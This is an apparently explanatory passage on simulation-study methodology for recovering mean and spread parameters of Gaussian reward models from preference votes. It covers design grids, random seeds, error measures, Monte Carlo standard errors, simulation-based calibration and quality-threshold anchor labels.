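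Placing jokes at random in the two-response datasets would change what the experiment tests. Some prompts would have two plain responses and others two jokes, so a model could recover the ratio by comparing prompts. That would be a reasonable study of pooling, but recovering the ratio would depend on the assumption that jokes have the same effect on every prompt.

Adding responses per prompt also adds votes. The researcher can separate the two effects by comparing conditions 13–15, which have 15,000 votes, with conditions 19–21, which have 14,000.

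### Where real data can help

A recovery study simulates its votes from a formula, but the values in the formula can come from real data. In the review by Morris and colleagues, only 28 of the 97 studies that simulated from a formula based any of their parameter values on data. Sauer (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, considers using real data a sensible answer to the complaint that simulations are too simple, but worries that researchers may overgeneralise from the datasets they happen to pick.

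For reward models, the number of responses, the number of votes and how often judges split can be taken from real preference data. The differences in s can't, because the study is testing whether they can be recovered from preferences, which is a good reason to try several levels. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) distinguishes features of a simulation that users can observe in their own data from features they can't. Someone with four responses per prompt and five votes per pair can look at just conditions 13–15, but doesn't know which of the three applies. A method that does acceptably in all three is therefore a better choice than one that excels in one and fails in another.

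### Why cross the factors?

Varying one factor at a time from condition 1 would take seven conditions instead of 27. But strong differences in s and extra votes would then each appear only with two responses per prompt, where no preference-only model can recover the spreads, even with more votes. The researcher would conclude that the Gaussian model can't recover spreads and that more votes make no difference. Both conclusions are probably false in condition 18, which this design leaves out.

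This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Crossing all the factors reveals interactions, and Morris and colleagues and Siepe and colleagues generally prefer it where feasible. If it would take too much computing time, Morris and colleagues suggest using the conditions already run to predict the result of an untried combination, then running it to check. Here, a researcher could predict condition 27 from the seven conditions already run, and the prediction would probably be wrong enough to show that more conditions were needed.

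### Conditions where the new model should gain nothing

The nine conditions with equal spreads measure how much the Gaussian model's extra parameters worsen recovery when there are no differences in disagreement to estimate. At best, the model matches a simpler one, and at worst it estimates differences that don't exist.

They can also produce a false success. Training often starts with all the spreads roughly equal. With two responses per prompt, the votes don't determine the ratio of spreads, so the estimates may stay near where they started. In condition 7 this would look like excellent recovery. In condition 9, where the true ratio is 2, the estimates would still be about equal, so the failure would be visible.

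The Bradley–Terry model is still incorrect when the spreads are equal, because it assumes Gumbel noise and the simulated noise is normal. To test the baseline when it is the true model, the researcher can add nine conditions with the same numbers of responses and votes, but draw the votes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The Bradley–Terry model should do at least as well as the Gaussian model in these conditions. If it doesn't, the most likely causes are a bug or poor training of the baseline.

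In a worked example, Morris and colleagues simulated trials with 500 patients and used three survival models to estimate a treatment effect whose true value was −0.5. The simplest model assumes that the underlying risk stays constant over time. When that was true, the estimates from all three models varied by the same amount (a standard deviation of 0.209), so the more flexible models lost almost no precision. When the risk rose over time, the simplest model was off by 0.049 on average, about 10% of the true effect, while the other two were off by 0.006 or less. Simulating only the rising risk would have shown that the flexible models reduce this error, but not whether they lose precision when the risk is constant.

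Bartoš and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a method may choose data-generating processes that favour it, and that small changes to the process can substantially alter the results. Readers could suspect such a choice if a study tested the Gaussian model only on data with strong differences in s.

### What the estimator can't know

One pitfall Morris and colleagues list is failing to distinguish the information available to the simulator from the information available to the estimator. The fitting procedure must not use the true r and s, because a researcher with real votes wouldn't have them.

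Researchers rarely make the obvious mistake of giving the model the true values, but subtler leaks are easier to miss. A researcher might train from several random starting points and keep the fit closest to the true spreads, or stop training when the error in r is smallest. Either would make recovery look better than anyone could achieve in practice. Keeping the fit with the lowest training loss is fine, because that requires only the votes. Fang and colleagues used the loss on held-out preferences, which anyone with real data could compute, to choose how much weight to give the anchor labels in their simulation.

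The form of the model can also leak information. In the joke design, a Gaussian model with one spread for jokes and another for everything else would already encode the fact that only jokes affect the spread. A fairer model computes r and log s as separate weighted sums of all eleven features, with the weights fitted to the votes.

### The design as code

van Kesteren (2025), in *Tidy simulation*, builds a simulation from four parts: a grid with one row per run, a function that generates data, a function that analyses them, and a table of results. Each row runs independently of the others, so a computer can run many at once, and changing one part leaves the rest alone. In that style, the joke design looks like this:

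```
grid = all combinations of
    responses: 2, 4, 8
    votes:     1, 5, 20
    spread:    none, mild, strong
    truth:     1 to 10
    dataset:   1 to 50

generate(row):
    with the random stream for this truth:
        w = 10 random weights, scaled so their squares sum to 1
    with the random stream for this truth and dataset:
        for each of 500 prompts:
            draw 10 standard normal features for each response
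            put a joke in half of the responses
            r = weighted sum of the features, using w
            s = value for this spread level, with or without joke
            for each pair of responses:
                P = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²))
                draw one number between 0 and 1 per vote
                soft label = share of those numbers below P
    return data (features, jokes, soft labels) and truth (r, s)

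analyse(data):
    for each model (Bradley–Terry, Gaussian):
        train from 5 random starting points
        keep the fit with the lowest training loss
    return both fits and any failures

for each row of the grid:
    data, truth = generate(row)
    fits = analyse(data)
    fix the zero and unit of truth and fits, prompt by prompt
    save the row's settings, the errors and any failures
```

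The grid has 13,500 rows, or 500 repetitions of each condition. How many repetitions a study needs depends on how precise its results have to be. The grid doesn't vary the model, so each dataset goes to both models. Morris and colleagues recommend this because an unlucky dataset then affects both models, which makes the comparison between them less noisy.

In van Kesteren's framework, the analysis function can receive the true values and use them to compute errors. The code above withholds these values until both models are fitted, so they are less likely to leak into the fitting.

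Even if only one fit in 10,000 fails, a grid of 27,000 fits has a 93% chance of at least one failure. The code therefore records failures and continues. Stopping would waste the run, and silently dropping failed fits could make the model that fails more often look better than it is.

### Three kinds of seed

A random seed is a number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws. Papers often report an average over, say, 20 seeds, but the conclusions readers can draw from that average depend on which parts of the experiment change with the seed.

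| What the seed changes | What stays fixed | What the variation shows |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser's starting point | Truth and data | Whether training gives a stable answer on one dataset |
| The data | Truth | How much estimates vary between samples from one truth |
| The truth | The recipe for drawing truths | Whether recovery holds across truths of that kind |

The variance of an estimate, such as ŝ for one response, splits into a part from the optimiser and a part from the data:

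Var(ŝ) = E[Var(ŝ | data)] + Var(E[ŝ | data])

The first term is the variance between restarts on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. The second is the variance between datasets after averaging over restarts. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) explains that running several seeds on a fixed training set measures only optimiser variance. That can leave out most of the uncertainty. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and found that data sampling contributed more variance than any other source, including the starting point.

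Redrawing the data can mean redrawing only the votes, or redrawing the prompts and responses as well. If only the votes change, the results apply to those prompts and responses. White and colleagues show how much this can matter in a study of missing data. When every repetition deleted values from the same full dataset, the estimates from two methods had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.17, but their standard errors averaged 0.52 and 0.46. The standard errors were larger because they allowed for variation in the full dataset, which the simulation had left out.

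Redrawing the truth supports the broadest claims, but how broad they can be depends on the number of truths drawn. The code above creates 500 datasets per condition from ten truths, so any claim about truths in general rests on a sample of ten. This hardly matters in the joke design, because any set of weights gives rewards with the same distribution. It could matter more in the simulation by Fang and colleagues, where r and s are complicated functions of random features. They drew those functions once, so their results apply to one truth. They averaged the results over 20 seeds but did not say whether a new seed meant new data, a new starting point or both, so it is unclear what kind of variation their error bands show.

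Averaging performance across conditions with different true parameter values can also hide failures. Morris and colleagues advise against it because a method should work for each value. A model that recovers strong differences in s but also estimates differences where there are none might look mediocre on average, and a reader would miss both facts.

### Random numbers and first checks

Careless seeding can make supposedly independent datasets overlap. Morris and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses four random numbers per dataset and starts each dataset one step further along the generator's sequence, so that the second dataset shares three of its four numbers with the first. They advise setting the seed once, saving the generator's state before each repetition, and using separate streams, which are non-overlapping stretches of the sequence, for repetitions that run in parallel.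 Van Kesteren suggests storing a seed in each row of the grid so that the researcher can replay any run that fails. Giving each dataset its own numbered stream both prevents overlap and lets the researcher replay failed runs.

Morris and colleagues and White and colleagues both recommend generating one very large dataset before the full run. For the joke design, this could be condition 18 with 1,000 votes per pair instead of 20. The researcher first checks the votes without fitting a model. When the gap is close to 1, the better response should win about 87% of votes between two plain responses and 71% between two jokes. The researcher then fits the Gaussian model, which should return a ratio of spreads close to 2.

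The large dataset should come from a condition with unequal spreads. Entering s² in place of s would then turn the true ratio of 2 into 4, whereas if every s were 1, the error would go unnoticed because 1² = 1. Morris and colleagues have seen good programmers make this mistake, since statistical notation usually describes a normal distribution by its mean and variance, but many software functions expect the mean and standard deviation.

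White and colleagues then suggest running about three repetitions and checking that the second and third differ, since code that resets the seed in the wrong place can produce the same dataset repeatedly. The joke design also includes a check that votes match one for one across conditions 1, 2 and 3, which use the same random streams and have the same vote probabilities.

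## How should recovery be measured?

A finished simulation leaves the researcher with true and estimated values of r and s for thousands of responses, and the same estimates can look excellent on one measure and terrible on another. Here are four sets of estimates for a prompt whose responses have true mean rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Estimates | Problem | Mean error | Root mean squared error | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
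|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 16 | Different zero and unit | 11.5 | 11.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 | Gaps half the true size | 0 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 9 | One estimate far too high | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | Neighbours swapped | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are wrong in any unit, but the first two may not be failures. The model would predict exactly the right votes if it also doubled every s in the first row or halved every s in the second.

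### Bias and root mean squared error

Bias is the average error of an estimate over many repetitions, where a repetition is one complete round of simulating a dataset and fitting the models to it. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, then takes the square root:

bias = (1/n) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θ)

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θ)²]

Here θ is the true value of the estimand, θ̂ᵢ is the estimate from repetition i, and n is the number of repetitions. The squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true ratio of two spreads is 2, and five repetitions give 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5. The bias is 0.1 and the RMSE is 0.33, so most of the error is random.

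Bias measures whether estimates are too high or too low on average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure for analysing trials that was unbiased even though almost none of its estimates were close to the truth. The estimates clustered in two groups, equally far above and below the true value. Morris and colleagues recommend plotting the raw estimates before computing any summary.

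If the researcher centres each prompt's true and estimated r on zero, the errors within a prompt add up to zero, so averaging them over responses gives a bias of zero for any model. A better measure is the bias in the estimated gap between the truly better response and the truly worse one. In the second row of the table, the estimated gap between the best and worst responses is 1.5 and the true gap is 3, so the bias is −1.5.

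Spreads are best scored using the logarithm of the ratio. If the true ratio is 2, estimates of 1 and 4 are off by the same factor in opposite directions. These errors cancel on a log scale, but the raw estimates average 2.5, which looks like a bias.

RMSE counts both systematic and random errors, so it is a reasonable overall score. But it doesn't show which kind of error dominates, and the ranking of two models can depend on the amount of data. In the joke design with a mild difference in s, for example, a model that assumes all spreads are equal always underestimates the log ratio by 0.34. The Gaussian model's standard error is roughly 0.12 with 3,000 votes, but would be about 0.34 with 400. With fewer votes than that, the equal-spread model would have the lower RMSE, even though it can't learn anything about spreads. Morris and colleagues therefore advise testing a range of sample sizes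 whenever RMSE is a performance measure.

### Interval coverage

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% confidence interval should contain it about 95% of the time. Coverage detects overconfidence that bias and RMSE miss because they use only the point estimates.

A Gaussian reward model doesn't supply such an interval by itself. The range r ± 1.96s should contain the latent utilities of 95% of judges, whereas an interval for r or s has to reflect how much the estimate would change with different data. That interval can come from the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the dataset, or from a Bayesian model.

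Poor coverage can come from bias or from intervals of the wrong width. If the bias equals one standard error, 95% intervals of the correct width cover the true value only 83% of the time. Quadrupling the amount of data halves the standard error, so if the bias stays the same, coverage drops to 48% because the intervals narrow around the wrong value.

Coverage can also look correct when bias and inaccurate standard errors offset each other. In the survival example by Morris and colleagues, the model that wrongly assumed a constant risk misestimated the treatment effect by about 10% on average, yet its 95% intervals contained the true value 96.0% of the time because its standard errors were 11.5% too large. To separate the two problems, they propose bias-eliminated coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the average estimate instead of the true value. For this model it was 97.2%,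 above the intended 95% because the intervals were too wide.

Very wide intervals also have high coverage, so a study should report their average width too.

### What correlation ignores

Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimates follow a straight line when plotted against the true values. For true values xⱼ and estimates yⱼ, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²]

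It ranges from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the order is right.

Neither correlation changes if someone adds a constant to every estimate or multiplies every estimate by the same positive number. In the first row of the table, each estimate is 10 plus twice the truth, so both correlations are perfect although no estimate is within 9 of its true value. A high correlation therefore can't show that a model recovered the zero point or unit of the true scale, and a single shift or positive rescaling of all the estimates can't explain a low one. Both points apply to the simulation by Fang and colleagues, which scores recovery of both r and s by correlation.

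Spearman correlation is insensitive to even more errors, since any increasing transformation preserves ranks. Suppose the true spreads are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, but a bug makes the code report variances, so the reported values are 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. The Spearman correlation is still 1, and even the Pearson correlation is 0.98.

Correlation also depends on how much the true values vary. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the Pearson correlation is about 0.89 when the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 0.25, even though the estimates are equally accurate. A lower correlation for s than for r may only mean that the researcher gave s a narrower range. When all the true spreads are equal, the correlation for s is undefined, so the nine equal-spread conditions in the joke design need another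 measure, such as the RMSE of the log ratio.

### When each prompt has its own scale

Suppose each of two prompts has two responses, with true rewards of 0 and 1. A model estimates 0 and 1 on the first prompt, and 5 and 6 on the second. Every reward difference within a prompt is right, but the Pearson correlation between true and estimated rewards across all four responses is only about 0.20. This is because the model used a different zero for the second prompt. Preferences between responses to the same prompt can't rule out such a shift.

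Pooling responses across prompts can also make a bad model look good. Suppose the true rewards are 0 and 1 on one prompt and 10 and 11 on another. A model that estimates 1 and 0 on the first and 11 and 10 on the second gets both comparisons backwards, but its pooled correlation with the true rewards is 0.98 because nearly all the variation is between prompts.

One solution is to compute the correlation separately for each prompt and then average. This requires several responses per prompt, since with only two the correlation is always 1 or −1 (or undefined if there is a tie). The average still ignores the size of the gaps.

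A second solution is to align the estimates with the truth before computing errors, using only transformations that leave the votes unchanged. For each prompt, the researcher finds the shift b and the positive multiplier c that minimise

Σⱼ [(c r̂ⱼ + b − rⱼ)² + (c ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²]

where r̂ⱼ and ŝⱼ are the estimates for response j. The same c has to apply to both r̂ and ŝ. Suppose two responses have a true gap of 1 and spreads of 1, and a model gets the spreads right but estimates a gap of 2. It predicts that the better response wins 92% of votes, when the true figure is 76%. Rescaling r̂ and ŝ separately would remove this error and give the model a perfect score.

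Alignment makes a model look slightly more accurate than it is, because it uses the truth to choose two numbers per prompt. With two responses, it makes two adjustments to four estimates. Standardising the truth and the estimates separately, as described earlier, avoids this, but one bad ŝ then changes the unit for the whole prompt. If researchers claim that some extra kind of data determines the zero and unit, they should report the raw errors, because alignment would hide any failure to determine them.

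The third solution is to score quantities that don't depend on the zero or unit. Within a prompt, these include the ratio of two spreads and the gap between two means divided by a spread. The cosine distance used by Schacht and colleagues is another example.

Some quantities don't depend on the scale's zero or unit but still can't be recovered, whatever scoring method is used. One example is the ratio of spreads when a prompt has only two responses.

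### Predicting votes is a different goal

Papers on reward models usually report how well a model predicts held-out preferences, meaning votes it didn't train on. Three measures are common:

- Accuracy is the share of votes won by the response the model favoured.
- Cross-entropy is the average of the training loss given earlier, with C set to 1 if the first response won the vote and 0 if it didn't.
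- The Brier score is the average of (P − C)², where P is again the predicted probability that the first response wins.

Accuracy, cross-entropy and the Brier score evaluate only the model's predicted probabilities. Observationally equivalent parameters give the same probability for every pair, so they get the same score on any set of votes. In the earlier example where A beats B 76% of the time, A could be as divisive as B or three times as divisive. If 76% is also the true share, both settings have an expected accuracy of 76%, a cross-entropy of 0.55 and a Brier score of 0.18.

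Accuracy is the least informative of the three for this purpose. A Gaussian model predicts that the response with the higher r will be preferred, so replacing all its spreads with random positive numbers wouldn't change its accuracy. Cross-entropy and the Brier score depend on the spreads, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the two settings described earlier have very different spreads, but their six vote shares agree to within 0.05 percentage points and their expected cross-entropy differs by less than 0.00001 per vote.

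Morris and colleagues make the general point that the best method for estimating a parameter may not be the best for predicting outcomes. A recovery study should therefore measure both. Schacht and colleagues report both the cosine distance and the error rate on pairs of prompts built from words held out of training. In a simulation, the researcher can also compare P with the true probability instead of with individual votes, which removes voting noise from the comparison. If the predicted probabilities are accurate but r and s are wrong even after alignment, the votes probably do little to constrain those parameters. If the probabilities are wrong too, the cause could be too little data, poor training or a bug.

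### How many repetitions?

A measured bias or coverage is itself an estimate, and would change if the researcher ran the simulation again with different random numbers. The Monte Carlo standard error measures this uncertainty. For bias and coverage, the formulas are:

Monte Carlo SE of bias = SD(θ̂) / √n

Monte Carlo SE of coverage = √(coverage × (1 − coverage) / n)

SD(θ̂) is the standard deviation of the estimates across repetitions. For a measure computed once per dataset, such as a correlation, the researcher can likewise divide its standard deviation across repetitions by √n.

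| Repetitions | SE of bias, as a share of SD(θ̂) | SE of coverage, if coverage is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 0.04 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.7 points |
| 1,900 | 0.02 | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 points |

To choose the number of repetitions, n, the researcher decides how much Monte Carlo error is tolerable and solves for n. In the joke design with 3,000 votes, the estimated log ratio has a standard error of about 0.12. Measuring its bias with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.01 therefore takes (0.12/0.01)² = 144 repetitions. Measuring coverage with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points takes about 1,000, so coverage determines how many repetitions are needed. The 500 repetitions in that design would be more than enough for bias and would give coverage a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

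Those figures assume that the repetitions are independent, which is true of the 500 in the joke design only if performance doesn't vary between its ten truths. Responses within a dataset aren't independent repetitions, because the 2,000 intervals from a fit to 2,000 responses share the same estimated weights and may all be wrong together. The researcher should compute the share of intervals that cover the truth in each dataset, then calculate the standard error from how much that share varies between datasets.

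Twenty seeds are enough to show large differences between models. If one model's correlation with the true s averages 0.9 and another's averages 0.4, and each varies by 0.05 between seeds, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.02, unless the two models' scores are negatively correlated. It is smaller if both models fit the same datasets and tend to do well or badly together. But 20 seeds can't establish that a model is nearly unbiased, because a bias of 0.4 standard deviations would be within two standard errors of zero. They are even less useful for checking coverage. Intervals that cover the truth 85% of the time would cover it in at least 19 of 20 runs about 18% of the time.

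Readers also need to know what an error band represents. Fang and colleagues shade one standard deviation across 20 seeds, while Schacht and colleagues shade one standard error across 25 runs. With 25 runs, the standard deviation is five times the standard error, so shading the standard deviation makes equally precise results look much less certain.

Of the 100 articles that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that stated the number of repetitions, only four justified it. The calculation takes little effort, and software such as *SimEngine* (2024) can do it automatically. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) set its numbers of repetitions in advance, based on the variances in a pilot run, and didn't change them after seeing the main results. This prevents a researcher from stopping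 as soon as the results look favourable.

The simulation error must be small relative to the differences under study. *A Bayesian likely responder approach for the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2025) used 200 repetitions, which gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at 95% coverage, and argued that this was small compared with the differences between its methods. An error of that size would be too large to distinguish 95% coverage from 93%.

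### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, called the prior, and updates it with data to produce the posterior. A Bayesian reward model would return a whole posterior distribution for each r and s, and a recovery study should check that distribution.

Comparing the posterior with one true value can mislead. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, illustrate this with a parameter that has a standard normal prior and a single observation with a noise variance of 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the observation happens to be 3. The correct posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth is more than two standard deviations away and correct code appears to have failed. Code that mistakenly set both variances to 10 would give a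 standard deviation of 2.24 and appear to have succeeded. (Talts and colleagues use an observation of 2.1 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, but the standard deviation should be 0.71, so the example needs a more extreme observation.)

Simulation-based calibration checks many true values, drawn from the prior. For the log ratio of spreads in the joke design, it would work like this:

1. Draw all the model's parameters from the prior, and record the true log ratio.
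2. Simulate a dataset of votes from those parameters.
3. Fit the model and take 99 independent draws of the log ratio from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the true value. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank.
5. Repeat with new parameters and new votes, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the code is correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution once the votes are fixed. The true value is therefore equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

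The shape of the histogram can show what went wrong. If the posteriors are too narrow, the truth is often below or above nearly all the draws, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. If the draws are systematically too low, the truth ranks high among them too often. In many Bayesian algorithms, each draw resembles the one before it, which also creates spikes at the ends, so Talts and colleagues keep only draws spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. They suggest about 20 simulated datasets per bar of the histogram, which means 400 fits for 20 bars. That many fits is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

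A model can pass this test without learning anything from the data. Suppose a bug makes the program ignore the votes and return draws from the prior. The true value also came from the prior, so its rank is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) tested this case on a model with two unknown means, and both parameters passed. When the researchers split the datasets into those with high averages and those with low averages, the ranks in the two groups were badly skewed in opposite directions, so the skews cancelled out overall.

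Their remedy is to also rank the likelihood, which depends on the data because it is the probability of the simulated data under a given set of parameters. A program that ignores the data draws its parameters from the prior. Those draws usually make the data less probable than the true parameters do, so the true parameters rank too high. In the test, this exposed the bug after a handful of simulations. Smaller errors are harder to catch. When the program ignored just one of 20 data points, the likelihood of the full dataset showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations.

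A reward model can also pass simulation-based calibration without learning anything, even when the code has no bug. In the two-response datasets of the joke design, the votes don't depend on the ratio of spreads. If the prior treats the ratio as independent of everything that affects the votes, the correct posterior for the ratio is the same as the prior. Modrák and colleagues prove that a correct posterior passes for every quantity, including the likelihood, so simulation-based calibration can't detect this. A researcher can detect it by comparing the widths of the posterior and the prior. If they are the same and the likelihood check passes, the code is probably fine and the votes contain no information about the ratio.

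The results also depend on the prior, because simulation-based calibration averages over parameter values drawn from it. An algorithm could work well on average and still fail for values like those behind a particular dataset. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that checks whether the computation works conditional on the observed data.

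## Do quality thresholds let a model recover both means and variances?

If latent utility is normally distributed, a researcher can determine both r and s from the shares of judges whose utility for a response reaches each of two known points on the reward scale. Fang and colleagues use this fact in a reward model that adds anchor labels to ordinary votes. In their simulation, the labels improved recovery of both parameters. But the labels also gave the model a lot of information that the preference-only baselines did not have, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fixing the scale.

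### From two percentages to r and s

Let τ₁ be the lower threshold and τ₂ the higher one. A response with mean r and standard deviation s reaches them with probabilities

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁) / s)

q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂) / s)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. Subtracting the second from the first removes r and leaves z₁ − z₂ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/s, so

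s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s z₁

The two percentages show how many standard deviations apart the thresholds are. The researcher already knows the distance between them in units of reward, and dividing that distance by the number of standard deviations gives s.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, two responses to the same prompt might give these results:

| Response | Reaches 0 | Reaches 1 | z₁ | z₂ | s | r |
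|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 84% | 69% | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The lower threshold alone couldn't distinguish A from B, because both reach it equally often. Adding votes wouldn't fully solve the problem, because stretching all the utilities for a prompt away from a single threshold τ, so that r becomes τ + c(r − τ) and s becomes cs, changes neither the votes nor the share of judges above τ. One threshold therefore fixes the zero point of the utilities but not their unit, and c can still differ from prompt to prompt.

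To fix the unit, a researcher needs a known distance on the reward scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. In one version, each comparison score is the reward gap minus a known margin, divided by a prompt-specific scale. Combining the scores around a triangle of three responses cancels the rewards and leaves only the known margins divided by the scale. If the margins are all zero, the result is zero for any scale, so the scale can't be recovered from it.

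Votes can test the assumptions of the threshold derivation, which doesn't use them. In the table, the gap between B and A is 1 and the combined spread is √(1 + 4) = 2.24, so B should win 67% of votes against A. If B won 80% of a large number of votes, the utilities might not be normal or independent, or judges might use a different scale when they grade one response than when they compare two.

Without votes, the normal assumption goes untested, because some r and s will fit almost any two percentages exactly. For example, 80% of users value the Pell Grant response at about −0.25 and 20% at about +1. If each group's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the true mean is 0 and the true standard deviation is 0.54. Even with unlimited labels, thresholds at 0 and 0.5 would give r = −1.03 and s = 1.81, while thresholds at −0.5 and 0 would give r = −0.15 and s = 0.26.

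### Where should the thresholds go?

Even when utilities are normal, badly placed thresholds give little information. Fang and colleagues show this with a determinant that measures how strongly the two percentages respond to changes in r and log s:

φ(z₁) φ(z₂) (τ₂ − τ₁) / s²

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The determinant is close to zero if the thresholds almost coincide, because the second percentage then nearly repeats the first. It is also close to zero if either threshold is far into a tail, where almost every judge gives the same label.

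The cost of poor placement can be large. Suppose a response has r = 0 and s = 1, and a researcher wants a standard error of 0.1 for r and 10% for s. Each judge in this calculation reports whether the response is below both thresholds, between them or above both. The numbers of judges are large-sample approximations:

| Thresholds | Below, between, above | Judges needed for r | Judges needed for s |
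|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 and 0.05 | 48%, 4%, 48% | 150 | 2,400 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 31%, 38%, 31% | 120 | 190 |
| −1 and 1 | 16%, 68%, 16% | 140 | 90 |
| 2 and 3 | 97.7%, 2.1%, 0.1% | 28,000 | 6,500 |

If the researcher could observe each judge's exact utility, estimating r would take 100 judges and estimating s would take 50. Using well-placed thresholds instead loses surprisingly little information. But the same two thresholds apply to every response, and a pair that suits an average response will be too low for a very good one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response with r = 4 and s = 1.5 would exceed both for 98% of judges.

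### Training on votes and anchor labels together

In the simulation, both anchor labels for a response come from the same draw of latent utility, so a response can't reach τ₂ without also reaching τ₁. The two labels amount to one grade on a three-point scale, with probabilities 1 − q₁ for the bottom grade, q₁ − q₂ for the middle and q₂ for the top. The anchor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed grade. Fang and colleagues train on

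total loss = preference loss + λ × anchor loss

where λ sets the weight on the grades. They chose it from 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 in the simulation and used 0.1 on real data. Such small weights can still matter, because the preference loss is completely flat in the directions that votes leave undetermined. Nothing in the votes pulls against the grades there.

Fang and colleagues also prove that the estimates of r and log s approach the true values as both datasets grow, if the model becomes more flexible at the right pace. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to

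n^(−α / (2α + d))

where n is the size of the smaller dataset, d is the number of input features and α measures how smooth the true functions are. This matches the best possible worst-case rate for ordinary regression, so estimating the variance as well as the mean doesn't slow convergence. The rate can be very slow, though. With 20 features, as in the simulation, and α = 2, halving the error would take about 4,000 times as much data.

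The theorem assumes that utilities are normal, that the features stay fixed during training, and that the graded responses come from the same population as the compared ones. It doesn't show that votes help. The proof relies on the loss rising as r and s move away from their true values, and it derives that rise entirely from the anchor loss. Votes enter the final bound only as an additional source of error, and the same steps would give a bound without that error for a model trained on grades alone. Votes may well improve the estimates in practice, since an upper bound can be loose, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

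### The simulation

Each simulated prompt x and response y is a list of ten numbers from a standard normal distribution. The true mean and standard deviation are

r = 2 [xᵀWy + ⅓ Σₖ tanh(xᵀaₖ/√10) tanh(yᵀbₖ/√10)]

s = 0.01 + (2.99/3) [σ(xᵀv₁/√10) + σ(yᵀv₂/√10) + σ((x⊙y)ᵀv₃/√10)]

The sum in the first formula runs over k = 1, 2 and 3. W is a 10 × 10 matrix of random weights, and the a, b and v terms are random vectors, all fixed once drawn. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, σ is the logistic function, and x⊙y multiplies x and y entry by entry. The first part of r depends on how the response matches the prompt, and the tanh terms add some curvature. The three parts of s depend on the prompt, the response and their combination.

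These formulas keep s between 0.01 and 3, but most values fall in a much narrower range. For typical draws of the weights, r has a standard deviation of about 2 across responses, while s averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.36. A model that assumed s = 1.5 everywhere would be wrong by about a quarter on average, so the task is mostly to recover modest differences in disagreement.

Fang and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Each comparison has one prompt and two responses, with a soft label that averages several simulated votes. The paper gives the number of votes as five in its description of the data but ten in its implementation details. For an evenly matched pair, the standard error of the soft label is 22 percentage points with five votes and 16 with ten, so anyone repeating the study would need to know which number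 is right.

Fang and colleagues trained the Bradley–Terry and Gaussian baselines on the soft labels, and the third model on both the soft labels and the anchor labels. The shared network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and they stopped training once the validation results stopped improving. In one set of runs, they kept between 10% and 100% of the anchor labels. In another, they kept all of them but changed a random 0% to 40% of the grades to one of the two wrong grades.

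The model with anchor labels did best at predicting votes and at recovering both r and s. It improved as the share of anchor labels rose and got worse as errors became more common. Even when 40% of the grades were wrong, it still clearly outperformed the preference-only Gaussian model.

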